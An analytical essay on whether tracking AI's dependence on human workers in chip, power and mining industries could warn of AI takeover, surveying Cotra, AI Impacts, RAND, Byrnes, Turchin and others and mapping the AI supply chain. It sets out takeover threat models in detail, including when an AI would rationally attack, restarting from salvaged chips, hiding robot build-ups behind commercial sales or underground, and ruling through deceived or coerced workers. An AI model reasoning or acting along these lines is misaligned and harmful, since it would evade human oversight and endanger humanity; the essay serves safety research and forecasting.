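# Industrial automation as a warning sign of AI takeover

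## Why AI's need for human workers is proposed as a warning sign

Artificial intelligence runs on computer chips in data centres, which people still build, power, cool and repair. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI could do serious harm and how to prevent it, propose measuring how much this work depends on people. They would treat a steep fall in that dependence as a warning sign of AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against its will, whether or not they kill anyone. They reason that an AI that killed its maintenance staff would eventually stop running, so while it needs a large staff, it has a reason to keep them alive.

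In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 interview in the magazine Asterisk with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Ajeya Cotra asked, "How many humans could drop dead today without affecting the AIs?" Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, wants researchers to work out how many people the AIs still need and track that number as it shrinks. She had only a rough guess at the present figure. A better estimate would require someone to go through the whole AI production chain (all the industries needed to make, power, house and repair the hardware AI runs on, including their own suppliers) and record what people and robots do at each step. She suggested starting with the level of automation in power production and at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for the AI firms.

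The number of human workers AIs still need matters to Cotra because it changes what a takeover would require. If AIs needed a million people, they would have to secure the cooperation of all of them. Once they need only thousands or hundreds, Cotra argues, a small group that an AI had coerced, or that had joined it willingly, might be enough. It also matters whether the work requires experienced chip engineers or only unskilled workers wearing head cameras and earpieces through which an AI directs them. Lee agrees that AIs could rely on such unskilled workers well before robots could do everything, but he expects this to take far more people than Cotra does.

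### Self-sufficient AI

In a January 2026 post in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra had already described the point at which AI needs no human workers, which she calls self-sufficient AI. She defines it as a set of AI systems with enough machines and industry to keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The definition includes the chips, the industry that produces and powers them, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. She offered it as a more clearly defined target for forecasts than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a term so loose that people already argue over whether AGI has arrived.

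Just to stay powered on, the AIs would have to operate robots that maintain the power plants, the grid and the buildings around the chips, and replace whatever failed. Making copies would require more. Cotra allows that they could at first fit extra copies onto the same hardware by distilling themselves into smaller models or writing more efficient code, but these savings would run out. They would then have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and build new data centres and power sources. Over longer periods they would need substitutes for scarce materials, ways to cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and protection against events such as geomagnetic storms. She thinks this would take scientific discoveries well beyond what humans have managed.

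An AI could be dangerous without being self-sufficient by Cotra's definition. An AI that could keep a fixed stock of machines running for fifty years, but never add to it, would not meet the definition, yet it could still kill people and operate without them for decades.

Cotra's definition depends on deployment as well as capability. Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had proposed a similar test of capability alone. In the version that ChainCatcher's *Vitalik* reproduces, an AI counts as AGI if, once loaded into a robot body, it could carry on civilisation by itself after all humans had disappeared. Cotra also requires the machines to be in place. AI systems might be able to run every part of the chain while people still build and service the power plants. If everyone then died, the AIs might not build and deploy robots in time to save the grid they run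 on, although she adds that they might find some creative way out. She sees the dependence on deployment as an advantage because she expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to race to automate themselves as soon as they can.

Deployment is more practical to measure than latent ability, because inspectors can count installed robots and unstaffed control rooms but can't count what AI could do. The drawback is that this count would be low, and falsely reassuring, if AI could quickly fill the remaining jobs but had not yet done so.

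### The argument in premises

AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, a post from a research group on the future of AI, sets out the case for the link between self-sufficiency and attack ("TAI" is transformative AI). Cotra relies on the same reasoning in shorter form. In steps, it runs:

1. The hardware that AI runs on wears out, and so do the power plants, grids and buildings around it.
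2. People now maintain and replace that hardware, and machines cannot yet do so without them.
3. An AI that aims to persist cannot afford to lose those people before it can replace them.
4. An attack meant to kill everyone should therefore come after AI has become self-sufficient.

Chips and power lines wear out, and the only dispute is over how fast. AI Impacts estimates that a GPU, the kind of chip that most AI runs on, lasts about five to seven years. To show why people are needed, it points to the semiconductor supply chain, where each step depends on a few key firms scattered around the world, and engineers carry much of the knowledge in their heads and pass it on through apprenticeship. Lee similarly suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies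 that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Her reply is about how long people will stay necessary, so it is compatible with the claim that they are necessary now.

The claim that an AI would not risk losing its workforce is easier to dispute. It assumes that the AI's goals take a long time to achieve, because an AI without such goals would have little use for survival. AI Impacts acknowledges that an AI might have no long-term goals, but argues that such an AI would also have less reason to seize resources and kill everyone. AI Impacts also notes that some humans commit murder-suicide, so the risk would be lower but not zero. An AI could also misjudge how well it would manage without humans.

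An AI could also kill everyone before it had learned to replace its hardware. It would inherit the world's existing chips, solar panels and warehouses of spare parts, and would only have to learn to replace them before they gave out. On the GPU figure above, it would have several years, or longer if it held some chips in reserve. AI Impacts answers that an AI that had never tried out all the skills in its supply chain would be staking its whole future on untested ones. It is hard to say how much this should deter a very capable AI. One commenter on the post complained that it overstated the difficulties because it didn't consider them from the perspective of an AI trying to solve them. The complaint is fair, so the post's conclusion is a tendency rather than a rule.

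Work at RAND, an American research organisation, supports part of the conclusion for a different reason. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer describes how his team examined whether AI could use nuclear war, engineered pathogens or climate change to kill everyone. They concluded that the attempt would fail unless the AI had four things: the objective of causing extinction, control over the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating without human support. A summary of the team's report in The Sociable describes the last as the ability to "survive and operate without human maintainers". Vermeer's reason for including it is that society would start to collapse before the last people died, and the AI would have to keep working to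 reach the survivors, such as communities that had isolated themselves from a pandemic. Even an AI with no interest in its own future would therefore have to outlast its workforce for a time. This is a weaker requirement than Cotra's, since killing the survivors does not require an AI to copy itself indefinitely.

The arguments above are about AI killing everyone, but Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control of it while still relying on people for key physical tasks. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* adds that once humanity had lost control, an AI would be in no hurry to kill everyone.

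### From a necessary condition to an indicator

If the argument holds, self-sufficiency is a necessary condition for one kind of attack by one kind of AI, so such an attack is unlikely as long as AI plainly could not survive without humans. For self-sufficiency to serve as a warning sign, people must also be able to observe it early enough to act.

Heavy industry looks promising on the first requirement. AI Impacts argues that an AI which practised the necessary skills beforehand would be much easier to catch than one which lied about its goals, since people can tell whether an AI is manufacturing semiconductors or maintaining its own electric grid. Cotra notes that an AI trying to take over soon would be taking steps towards greater self-sufficiency, which people could watch for. But an AI could anticipate being watched. The online post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure,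 but not necessarily nanotech* presents the argument that humans would see a conventional robot infrastructure going up and attack it before it was complete, which gives an AI a reason to prefer a less visible route. Cotra also mentions that an AI might manipulate or coerce people into secretly building what it needs.

Economists classify indicators by when they change relative to an event such as a recession. A leading indicator changes early enough before the event to leave time to act. Housing permits are an example, because builders apply for fewer of them some months before the economy shrinks. Factory output is a coincident indicator because it falls during the recession. Unemployment is a lagging indicator, which confirms what has already happened, because it often keeps rising after the recovery has begun.

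Automation could be a leading or a lagging indicator, depending on how AI takes over. Robots have to work in the mines and power plants before AI can survive without people, so if AI waits until it is self-sufficient, the human workforce should shrink before the attack. If AI gained control first and automated the supply chain afterwards, with nobody able to object, the workforce would shrink only after the takeover.

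Self-sufficiency would be a poor warning sign because people could easily miss its arrival. In a later 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines stages of a sector's automation by what would happen to its output if all the people left. Today every major sector would lose all its output; without farmers, for example, tractors would stand idle. A sector reaches what she calls adequacy when the loss first drops below 100%, meaning the machines can produce something by themselves. It reaches parity when removing the AIs would slow the work more than removing the humans, and supremacy when output would rise if the humans left. She doubts that anyone will easily tell when AI research reaches adequacy, because nobody would bother to hand over the work as soon as AI could barely do it. The same must be true of a chip factory, whose owners will not send the staff home as a test. This difficulty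 explains the interest in tracking a measure of AI's need for human workers as it falls.

Lee doubts that the number of human workers needed will fall to zero. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job with cheap specialised machines, hire a person for the rest, and then expand the whole system. He would instead watch for humanoid robots, which could take over a growing share of the workforce without a redesign of each workplace. If robotics advanced rapidly but produced few humanoids, that would suggest to him that people remain essential. Cotra would count any automation that takes over more of the production chain, so a new row of fixed robot arms in a factory would change her estimate more than his.

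Others besides Cotra have looked for measurable signs of danger from AI. In *The Ecology of AI Risk*, Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) derive three indicators from ecological models of populations and ecosystems.

### Ability, intention and success

The level of industrial automation indicates, at best, whether AI could do without people. It does not show whether an AI would attack them or whether the attack would succeed. Even as a measure of AI's ability to do without people, it needs careful interpretation, because plenty of automated machinery runs on ordinary software under its owner's control. An AI would still have to take control of a mine that runs without miners before it could rely on it.

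Whether an AI would attack depends largely on its goals. Joe Carlsmith, in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, asks when an AI would have good reason, by its own standards, to try to take over the world. It would have to be able to make and carry out plans. It would also have to care about outcomes far enough ahead for a takeover to be useful; an AI that must fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that needs longer. Finally, its incentives would have to favour the attempt, which depends on how likely success looks, how bad failure would be, how much the AI could get peacefully, and whether it has inhibitions against things like lying or killing. Automation affects these incentives because a robot workforce removes one way in which defeating humanity could be disastrous for the AI. But the level of automation doesn't show what an AI's goals are, since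 a harmless AI and a hostile one could exist alongside identical factories.

A successful takeover would also require abilities of a different kind. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. The article lists abilities that AI would have to improve greatly, including planning on its own over long periods, concealing its actions, escaping supervision, getting into systems that act on the real world, and withstanding efforts to switch it off. A count of mine workers would not measure these abilities or people's capacity to survive an attack. Vermeer's team, which deliberately left aside whether an AI would want to kill everyone, found that doing so would be very hard, partly because people are so numerous and widely scattered, so an AI that no longer needed human labour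 could still try and fail.

To turn Cotra's question into a usable warning sign, researchers first have to choose which danger it should warn of, because measures that change before an extinction attack may change only after a loss of control. They then have to map the production chain far upstream, and Clara Collier, who conducted the Asterisk interview, remarked how hard it is to separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy. The map lets them decide what to measure and take readings in actual factories, power plants, mines and ports. They also have to estimate the warning time, which is the interval between the alarm and the danger, minus the delay in reporting. Governments and companies can decide what to do at a given reading only after these steps. Some measures should not wait for a reading, and Cotra says it would be a mistake to hold back work on alignment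 and control until a self-sufficient AI population obviously exists.

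## Deciding which kinds of takeover the gauge can warn of

A gauge of industrial automation can warn of a takeover only if the AI has to replace its human workers before it acts. Writers on AI risk have described several routes to takeover that do not require this. Anyone building the gauge therefore has to ask how much automation each route requires and whether it would happen before the takeover.

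### Killing everyone after replacing the workforce

The gauge is best suited to an AI that replaces its human workforce and then attacks. AI Impacts developed its argument in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk. He had suggested that losing a conflict with a very capable AI would look at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead within the same second. AI Impacts points out that both sides can lose a conflict, as they would if everyone died while the machines still depended on people. An AI taking this route would therefore need to be nearly self-sufficient before it attacked.

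AI Impacts doubts that better robots alone would enable AI to run a chip factory. A robot with hands as good as a person's would still lack the unwritten skills of chip engineers. Sales of dexterous robots would therefore make AI seem closer to doing so than it was. But this obstacle may be smaller for AI than for human organisations, because a company has to train each engineer separately, whereas AI systems could copy what one of them had learned to all the others.

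AI Impacts expects people to notice if an AI tests machines that could replace them. People might even ask for such a test by having an AI design von Neumann probes (spacecraft that build copies of themselves from whatever material they find), which AI Impacts considers an obviously dangerous request. But an AI may not need to arrange a test. Companies that automate their plants to save money will find out which jobs machines can do, and so will the AI systems running those plants. People would see this happening and have no particular reason for alarm. The gauge would still move before the attack if it counted ordinary commercial automation.

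In an online discussion of the same argument, one participant replied that an AI could attack before it controlled chip-making, as long as it was confident of building the missing industry later. It might not even need to refuel the power plants for some time, since homes and offices would no longer draw electricity and the AI could redirect stocks of fuel and materials to its own use.

If that is right, the AI has to weigh the danger of waiting against the danger of acting early. While it waits, people may shut it down or launch a rival AI with different goals. If it attacks early, it may not build what it lacks soon enough. Let *p* be the AI's estimate of the chance that it could rebuild after attacking today, and *q* its estimate of the chance that it would get through the wait and then succeed. An AI that cared only about its own survival would attack today whenever *p* was greater than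 *q*. If *p* were 60% and *q* were 50%, it would attack while people still staffed most of the production chain, but if *q* were 90%, it would wait.

AI Impacts calls a gamble on untested skills an unacceptable risk, but an AI might accept it if waiting looked worse. Automation raises *p*, so the gauge tracks part of this calculation, but it does not track *q*, which falls when people tighten their control over AI or when a rival system nears completion. An AI in a precarious position might attack at a level of automation that a secure one would consider far too low. The gauge would give the longest warning of a patient AI that expected no interference.

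### Restarting from a small stock of machines

Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain's learning methods might carry over to AI, and a critic of his forecasts disagree about how low that level could be. Byrnes expects the dangerous kind of AI to come from a small group working on a new type of algorithm, probably in 5 to 25 years, and to need very little hardware. He thinks superintelligence may well arrive before its developers have finished testing it, in a world not wildly different from today's. The mines, power plants and chip factories would still be full of workers, and the gauge would show that AI depended heavily on them.

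The critic thought this dependence would protect people for some time. Robots and solar cells rely on modern industry, the critic argued, and would stop working within weeks or months without it. In most takeovers that came before the economy was automated, the critic thought AIs would then need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could keep producing robots, because they would have very little computing power and easily reached resources would be scarcer.

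Byrnes answered with a thought experiment. Suppose that everyone has died and that one AI, as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, is running on a chip connected to a solar panel, with two robots under its control. Each time the robots salvage another chip and panel, they can run another copy of the AI, and they can build more robots from salvaged parts. Byrnes asked what would break within weeks or months. The critic said that the grid would collapse within days and that the chips would have no electricity after two weeks at most. Byrnes replied that he had included the solar panel so that the AI would not need a grid. He granted that home solar panels in his area shut off when the grid fails, but thought that a resourceful electrical engineer could get round this with car batteries and other common parts.

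The critic then conceded the point, explaining that the earlier objection had assumed an AI connected to the grid. The critic agreed that an AI with another source of power could rebuild its supply chains from scratch, though slowly and painfully. The forecast of failure within weeks or months therefore applies to an AI that runs in large data centres on the public grid, but not to one that can run on scattered chips and solar panels.

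That leaves the question of whether a small stock of machines could grow before it wore out. The number of robots would rise only if each robot built, on average, more than one working successor before it failed. Some people who have discussed similar scenarios doubt that this would happen with salvaged parts, because each new robot might be clumsier and less reliable than the one that built it, and the work would wear out the builder. Others reply that the AI would inherit everything people had made and could take decades over the job.

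Facts about hardware could settle much of this. AI Impacts estimates that a GPU lasts five to seven years, but Byrnes cites reports of GPUs that have lasted for decades, and he expects an AI that could not replace its chips to keep them cool and free of dust. Both figures may be right if the shorter one describes chips that work hard in data centres. Unused chips should last longer still, and one estimate in these discussions puts their working half-life at several decades. Makers design rooftop solar panels to last 25 to 30 years. Byrnes and his critic leave open how long a robot would last under constant use, although its motors and joints, on which the whole restart depends, wear out faster than panels.

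A large stock of spare chips would let an AI delay making new ones, but only for so long. If an AI must keep *n* chips running and each lasts *L* years in use, a stock of *N* chips will last *L* × *N* / *n* years, as long as chips in storage do not age. A million chips that last six years each could keep 10,000 running for 600 years. But if stored chips go bad after 30 years, the AI would have to put its last good ones into service in year 30, and they would fail around year 36. Beyond a certain size, a larger stock makes no difference, and the AI must learn to make new chips before the old ones go bad. Byrnes thinks an AI could collect hundreds of millions of GPUs from homes and data centres, so storage life would probably matter more than the number of chips.

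The amount of computing needed to control each robot matters more than either. Byrnes expects human-level AI to run on something like a single gaming GPU. Others assume that controlling a robot in real time will always take 10,000 high-quality GPUs or more. With a million salvaged chips, an AI could control a million robots on Byrnes's assumption, but at most a hundred on the second. The second assumption also makes power a problem, because 10,000 high-quality GPUs draw several megawatts, far more than a rooftop of solar panels supplies.

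Byrnes's figure rests largely on his own theories of what the brain computes. A commenter on his essay objected that the brain has about 100 trillion connections, and that storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes of memory, thousands of times what a gaming GPU holds. The commenter admits that brain connections are only very roughly equivalent to the numbers stored in an AI model. Neither estimate is firm, and whether this route is possible depends on which is closer to the truth.

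Byrnes adds that an AI restarting industry would not have to copy today's chipmaking, which companies have designed to be cheap at large scale rather than simple. The most advanced factories print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that are very hard to build. An AI could instead draw the patterns with electron beams. This is far slower, but Byrnes thinks the machines are much easier to make, and an AI could compensate by filling warehouses with them. If he is right, a gauge based on the existing chip industry would overstate what an AI has to master.

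A restart would need some robots, chips and independent sources of power, but it would not need any particular mine or factory to run without people, so the gauge would give no warning. Separately tracking the number of general-purpose robots and the amount of off-grid power would be more informative, though nobody knows what levels should cause concern.

### Building new infrastructure

Alexei Turchin, who writes about existential risks, argues that an AI would need infrastructure that works without people before it could kill everyone and survive. Without robots, he says, an AI could still rule over living people or destroy itself along with humanity. He considers two forms this infrastructure might take.

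A gauge of mines and factories would not warn of a takeover through nanotechnology, meaning microscopic machines that copy themselves and arrange matter atom by atom. Ordinary industry would play almost no part in it. In Turchin's account, nanotechnology would suit an AI well because it could develop the machines quickly and secretly, without human labour, and move its own computation onto them. Turchin also observes that many people think both nanotechnology and superintelligence unlikely, and the combination even less likely. Byrnes answers doubts about feasibility with the example of the brain, which shows that computing devices can assemble themselves from common raw materials. This is evidence that the technology is possible, but little evidence of how soon an AI could invent it. Byrnes's critic expects any technology that removes the need for supply chains to take at least a year of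 real-world experiments. If so, there might be warning signs in laboratories.

Turchin's other form of infrastructure is ordinary robots, which he considers for readers who reject both nanotechnology and superintelligence. An AI first gains control of one country and rules through human figureheads. It then has robots build more robots, and chip factories are the main difficulty. Turchin guesses that this might take around a year. The robot infrastructure would have to grow until it was comparable in size to the world economy, and he thinks it would be hard to hide. The country would be most vulnerable to outside attack until the infrastructure was complete.

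In this scenario, the gauge would move before the AI could do without people, because the AI would first need working robots. But someone would have to be measuring automation in the right country. An AI that ruled a country through figureheads would also control the country's official statistics, and Turchin expects it to build underground if it can. A gauge that relied on company and government reports would miss the case where it was most needed, unless outsiders could also see signs such as unusual machinery imports or heat from hidden plants.

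One commenter told Turchin that the AI would not need secrecy. If it could offer data centres maintained by robots, companies would gladly buy them and help with whatever the machines could not yet do. Turchin agreed that the infrastructure would have to look peaceful and might consist of robots that companies had bought for their factories. This weakens the argument, which he shares with AI Impacts, that the build-up would be visible. People would see the robots arrive, but they could not tell a hostile build-up from strong commercial sales of robots, and the gauge would rise in both cases.

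### An AI that disregards or misjudges its survival

When a route to human extinction gives warning, it does so because the AI wants to keep running and therefore waits for robots. An AI indifferent to its own survival would have no reason to wait. It might have a goal it could achieve in a few weeks, before its power failed, or it might value destruction more than anything it could do afterwards, as in the murder-suicides that AI Impacts mentions.

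Indifference would also make total extinction harder. An AI that stopped when the grid failed would probably never reach the isolated communities mentioned in The Sociable's summary of the RAND report. But it could still kill a large part of humanity before then without the gauge moving.

Error is a more troubling possibility, because it could affect even an AI that wanted to survive. An AI might believe it could run a chip factory and discover after the attack that it could not. Underrating itself would do no harm, because the AI would wait longer than necessary and give people more warning. If there are many AI systems, the two kinds of mistake do not cancel out, because the first to attack is likely to be one that overrates itself. Suppose 20 systems each have a 5% chance of overrating themselves badly enough to attack. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one does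 so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Copies of a single model would tend to make the same mistakes, which would lower the figure.

A low level of industrial automation therefore makes an attack irrational for a well-informed AI that wants to persist and can safely wait. If any of those conditions fails, an attack could come at any level of automation.

### Ruling through human workers

An AI could keep its human workforce instead of replacing it, by paying people, deceiving them about whom they were working for, or coercing them. AI Impacts accepts that an AI could enslave or persuade people with the necessary skills until it had acquired those skills itself. It considers this much harder than winning over a small, selected group, because workers in the chip supply chain are spread across the world and may differ in ideology. Estimating how small the workforce would have to become before coercion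 was practical would require a count of the people involved.

The difficulty may be less than it seems, because these workers already cooperate without sharing a loyalty to anyone. They work because an employer pays them, and few know who finally decides what the company does. A commenter on Turchin's post gave the example of police officers who check someone's identity and make an arrest because the computer shows a warrant. An AI that controlled the records or the company that paid the wages would not have to persuade each worker separately. Turchin doubted that this could go far, since large countries with nuclear weapons might resist once they saw others fall under AI control. The commenter thought that any country that gave up AI to resist would fall behind those that kept it.

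Byrnes observed that Joseph Stalin became dictator of the Soviet Union with only human intelligence and charm, and asked why an AI could not do the same. His critic replied that Stalin already held a powerful office, was willing to wait, and took over a state whose industry and logistics other people had built. The critic meant this as a reason to expect a slow takeover, but it is also a reason to expect no warning from industrial automation, because a ruler who inherits a working economy and its workers does not need to automate anything first.

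The AI could then replace the workers later, since, as the Existential Risk Observatory notes, an AI already in control would be in no hurry. On this route the gauge gives no warning, because it moves only after the takeover. Earlier evidence would have to come from data on who gives orders and who controls the money, which a workforce survey doesn't collect.

### Gradual loss of human influence

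People could also lose control without any AI setting out to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they cannot run without people. People influence them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because governments need taxpayers and soldiers and companies need staff. Both kinds of influence weaken as AI takes over the work and the thinking. The systems also affect one another, so companies that no longer need workers can press governments for rules that suit them, and governments that draw their revenue from AI have less reason to listen to citizens.

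Ordinary competition is enough to cause this loss of human influence, because each company or state that hands a task to AI gains an advantage over those that do not. No AI has to seek power, and there is no single decision at which control is lost. This counts as AI takeover only if people object. If they wanted their influence back and could not get it, AI systems would control humanity's future against its will, even without having planned to.

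Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer while their share of the economy and their say in it shrink, from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer secure what they need to live. About 60% of US GDP now goes to people as pay for their work, and a fall in that share would be a direct sign of relative disempowerment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path to absolute disempowerment in which capable AI becomes widely used, displaces people from paid jobs and leaves them unable to afford basic necessities. The paper classes this risk as unintentional and caused by many AI systems together. It places much of the remedy late in that path, in managing how AI enters society and ensuring that people's needs are met.

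On this route, people lose influence through automation itself rather than through a later seizure of power that it makes possible, so a measure of automation is a coincident indicator of the loss. The measure would also have to cover work outside the AI production chain, because much of the influence that concerns Kulveit and colleagues comes from work in offices, media and government. AI could take over much of that work while people still did most of the mining and repair. A gauge confined to the production chain would then lag behind the loss of influence, and labour's share of national income would be a better guide.

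Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the process may not unfold so smoothly. He examines this account alongside a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and finds that both include feedback that makes matters worse but none that counteracts it. In both, people slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He thinks workers and voters would interpret what was happening to them and organise against it, so the trend might branch, reverse or break off suddenly. What people believe can matter as much as the facts, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Similarly, publishing a reading of the gauge could set off a backlash or a rush to automate, which would change the next reading.

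Jedlička gives good reasons not to extrapolate automation figures in a straight line. He does not estimate how strong the resistance would be, and he offers his historical comparisons as illustrations rather than predictions. Kulveit and colleagues could also reply that the power to resist depends partly on being needed. A strike by miners or grid engineers works while the mines and the grid cannot run without them. Resistance would therefore be most effective early, when fewer people saw a reason for it. A coincident gauge could still be useful for measuring how much of that bargaining power remained.

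### The routes compared

In this table, "leads" means the gauge would move before the takeover, "coincides" means it would move during the takeover, and "silent" means it need not move beforehand.

| Route | Automation needed | What the gauge would do |
|---|---|---|
| Killing everyone after replacing the workforce | Nearly the whole AI production chain, including repair | Leads, if the AI can afford to wait |
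| Killing everyone and restarting from leftover machines | Some robots, chips and off-grid power; no automated industry | Silent |
| Killing everyone by means of new self-replicating technology | None in ordinary industry | Silent |
| Building a robot economy inside one captured country | A complete production chain in that country | Leads, if outsiders can take readings there |
| Attack by an AI that is indifferent to its survival or overrates itself | None | Silent |
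| Ruling through paid, deceived or coerced workers | None | Silent; lags if the AI automates afterwards |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Widespread, in offices as well as industry | Coincides; lags if office work goes first |

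## Mapping the industries that AI depends on

Industrial automation gives the longest warning of an AI takeover when an AI has to take over or build a production chain before it can do without people. To judge how close that is, researchers need to list the stages of the chain and what each supplies to the others. A running data centre is the natural starting point. For everything in it, they ask what it uses up while running, which of its parts wear out, and what machines made it, then repeat the questions for each answer.

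### From the data centre to the mine

A data centre uses electricity continuously. Transformers and power lines deliver it from stations that burn fuel, split uranium or collect energy from sun, wind and water. Nearly all of the electricity turns into heat, so the building also needs pumps, fans and chillers, and often a water supply. Fibre cables carry data in and out.

The chips that AI runs on wear out, so the map includes the chip factories, or fabs, that make replacements. A fab builds circuits in layers on wafers, which are thin discs of very pure silicon. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, prints a pattern on the coating and etches away what the pattern leaves exposed. The fab needs printing and etching machines, industrial gases and extremely clean water. The wafers begin as quartz in a mine, and the printing machines contain lasers and mirrors that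 very few companies can make. Other mines supply copper, tin and rare earths, and ships, trains and lorries carry goods between the stages.

Globaia's *Machine Intelligence Infrastructure*, a public interactive map from 2026, covers much of this chain. It shows 109 stages and 213 dependencies between them, arranged in ten layers from raw materials to AI services. Someone with only a general knowledge of computing would miss some of these dependencies, along with the people who work in the industries involved. For example, Brazilian sugarcane goes into an insulating film inside Nvidia's chips, and steel mills in Ukraine supplied neon for chipmakers' lasers.

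The map's data files list each stage's layer, country, coordinates, sourced description, date of last check and confidence rating. The rating is based on the number of independent sources, so a stage with four or more is rated "high" regardless of their quality. Each dependency has a type, such as material, equipment, power or design. The files have no field for a stage's number of workers, its stocks or how long it would keep running unattended. Anyone building the gauge would have to add these.

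Globaia also gives each stage a risk score out of 100, which measures how easily a trade dispute or an accident could interrupt supply. The largest contributions are 30 points for a bottleneck and 25 for a sole supplier. The map marks 32 stages as chokepoints, where one company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. The scores can't replace labour data, because an ordinary copper mine with many competitors would score low even if it needed thousands of miners.

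The map includes a parallel Chinese chain with its own chipmakers and equipment suppliers. An AI would need only one complete chain, so the gauge should follow whichever complete chain depends least on people. Averaging a highly automated chain with a barely automated one would understate the risk.

### Freight and robots

None of the ten layers covers freight. The lines on the map show what moves between stages, but not the ports, ships and lorries that move it, or the industries that build and fuel them. There is no layer for robots either. Leaving robots out is reasonable for a map of today's supply chain, but a map of what AI would need without people has to include whatever would replace each worker.

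*Toward deep automation*, an essay in technologist Eric Drexler's newsletter AI Prospects, argues that automated industry would rely mostly on simple machines that each make one motion, rather than on humanoid robots. Such machines already perform most of the motions in factories. If a product takes 1,000 motions, a line of 1,000 of these machines can do the work of 1,000 general-purpose robots. If each machine also costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the line produces 1,000 times as much for the same money. The essay therefore predicts that the important step will be AI that designs production machinery and has machine tools make the parts.

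The argument is strong for mass production but much weaker for repairs. In the interview with Cotra and Lee, Lee lists jobs such as climbing telephone poles to replace cable and moving through crawl spaces to connect it. These jobs vary from site to site and are so scattered that a person or robot has to be near each one. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over this kind of work. The map therefore needs to include mobile robots and their motors, gearboxes, batteries and sensors, as well as machine tools and the specialised machinery they make.

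Adding robots to the map also turns the chain into a loop, because robots need chips and, on this map, the fabs that make chips need robots. If the whole loop stopped, it could not restart itself. An AI would need enough working robots on the day people disappeared to keep the loop going until new ones arrived.

### Three places to stop

The boundary between the industries that support AI and the rest of the economy, which Clara Collier asked about in the interview, becomes hard to draw a few steps up the supply chain. A quartz mine needs lorries, lorries need tyres, and tyre factories need rubber, steel and machinery. The workers at every stage need food, housing and doctors.

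Some of these industries are needed only to support human workers. If no one works in the mine, no one has to feed the miners, so most farming comes off the map, though sugarcane stays. Clothing and hospitals come off too. The remaining map is still very large, and how much of it matters depends on what the AI is supposed to be able to do. Cotra describes the work of staying powered on, repairing and replacing what breaks, and making more copies, and these suggest three cut-offs for which industries to include.

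| Cut-off | What AI must do without people | Stages on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Keep existing AI running | Supply power and cooling, and make repairs from spare parts already in stock | Power stations, fuel, grid, cooling, network links, repair robots |
| Replace worn-out hardware | Make new chips, robots and power equipment as fast as the old ones fail | All of the above, plus fabs and their suppliers, robot factories, mines and freight |
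| Grow | Make more hardware than it loses, and house and power it | All of the above on a larger scale, plus construction and new power stations |

The second and third cut-offs cover many of the same industries but require very different levels of output. A supply chain has to make about 167,000 chips a year to maintain a stock of a million that each last six years, and nearly 1.2 million to double that stock within a year. Power for the added chips may take longer to supply than the chips themselves. 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* reports that a new AI data centre can be running in a year, while the energy infrastructure for it could take a decade. Some of that time is presumably spent on permits and financing, which an AI in sole control would not need.

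Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI uses the third cut-off, but relying on that cut-off alone would give a late warning, since an AI that met only the first or second could already be dangerous. It makes sense to draw the map once, mark which stages fall inside each cut-off, and take a separate reading for each of the three cut-offs.

*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) divides the task by technology instead. It lists 21 technologies that AI would need to sustain itself physically, with separate entries for self-repair, the supply of spare parts, the replacement of ageing hardware and self-replication. The list is a useful check on a map drawn by industry because it includes tasks that have no factory of their own, such as diagnosing faults and protecting equipment from weather and animals. The paper's estimate that complete self-sustainability could take more than a century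 at current technology levels deserves little weight, because it is based on difficulty ratings that Yamakawa got from language models.

### Closure

A map that stops at a chosen cut-off may still miss industries that AI depends on. Researchers who study self-replicating machines describe completeness in terms of closure, the share of its own parts, materials and energy that a set of machines can produce for itself. A system with full closure needs nothing from outside except raw materials and sunlight or fuel that it gathers itself.

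The idea received its most detailed early treatment in the summer of 1980, when NASA brought together a group at the University of Santa Clara in California to consider uses of automation in space. One team designed a factory for the Moon that could build copies of itself. It would start as a 100-ton "seed" with robots for mining and paving, plants for extracting chemicals and making parts, an assembly section, a central computer and a roof of solar cells. The team's trial design assumed that the seed could produce its own weight in new machinery in a year. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath 1982) published the results.

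Freitas and Zachary (1981), in a shorter paper on the same design, set out three requirements:

- *Matter closure*: the system can obtain every material it contains and make and assemble every part.
- *Energy closure*: it can generate enough power, in the right form, to do so.
- *Information closure*: it can direct the whole process without instructions from outside.

A factory on the Moon could work even if it lacked some of the information it needed, because people on Earth could operate it remotely. A capable AI could control the machines itself, but it is unclear whether it would also have the unwritten knowledge that AI Impacts says chip engineers have.

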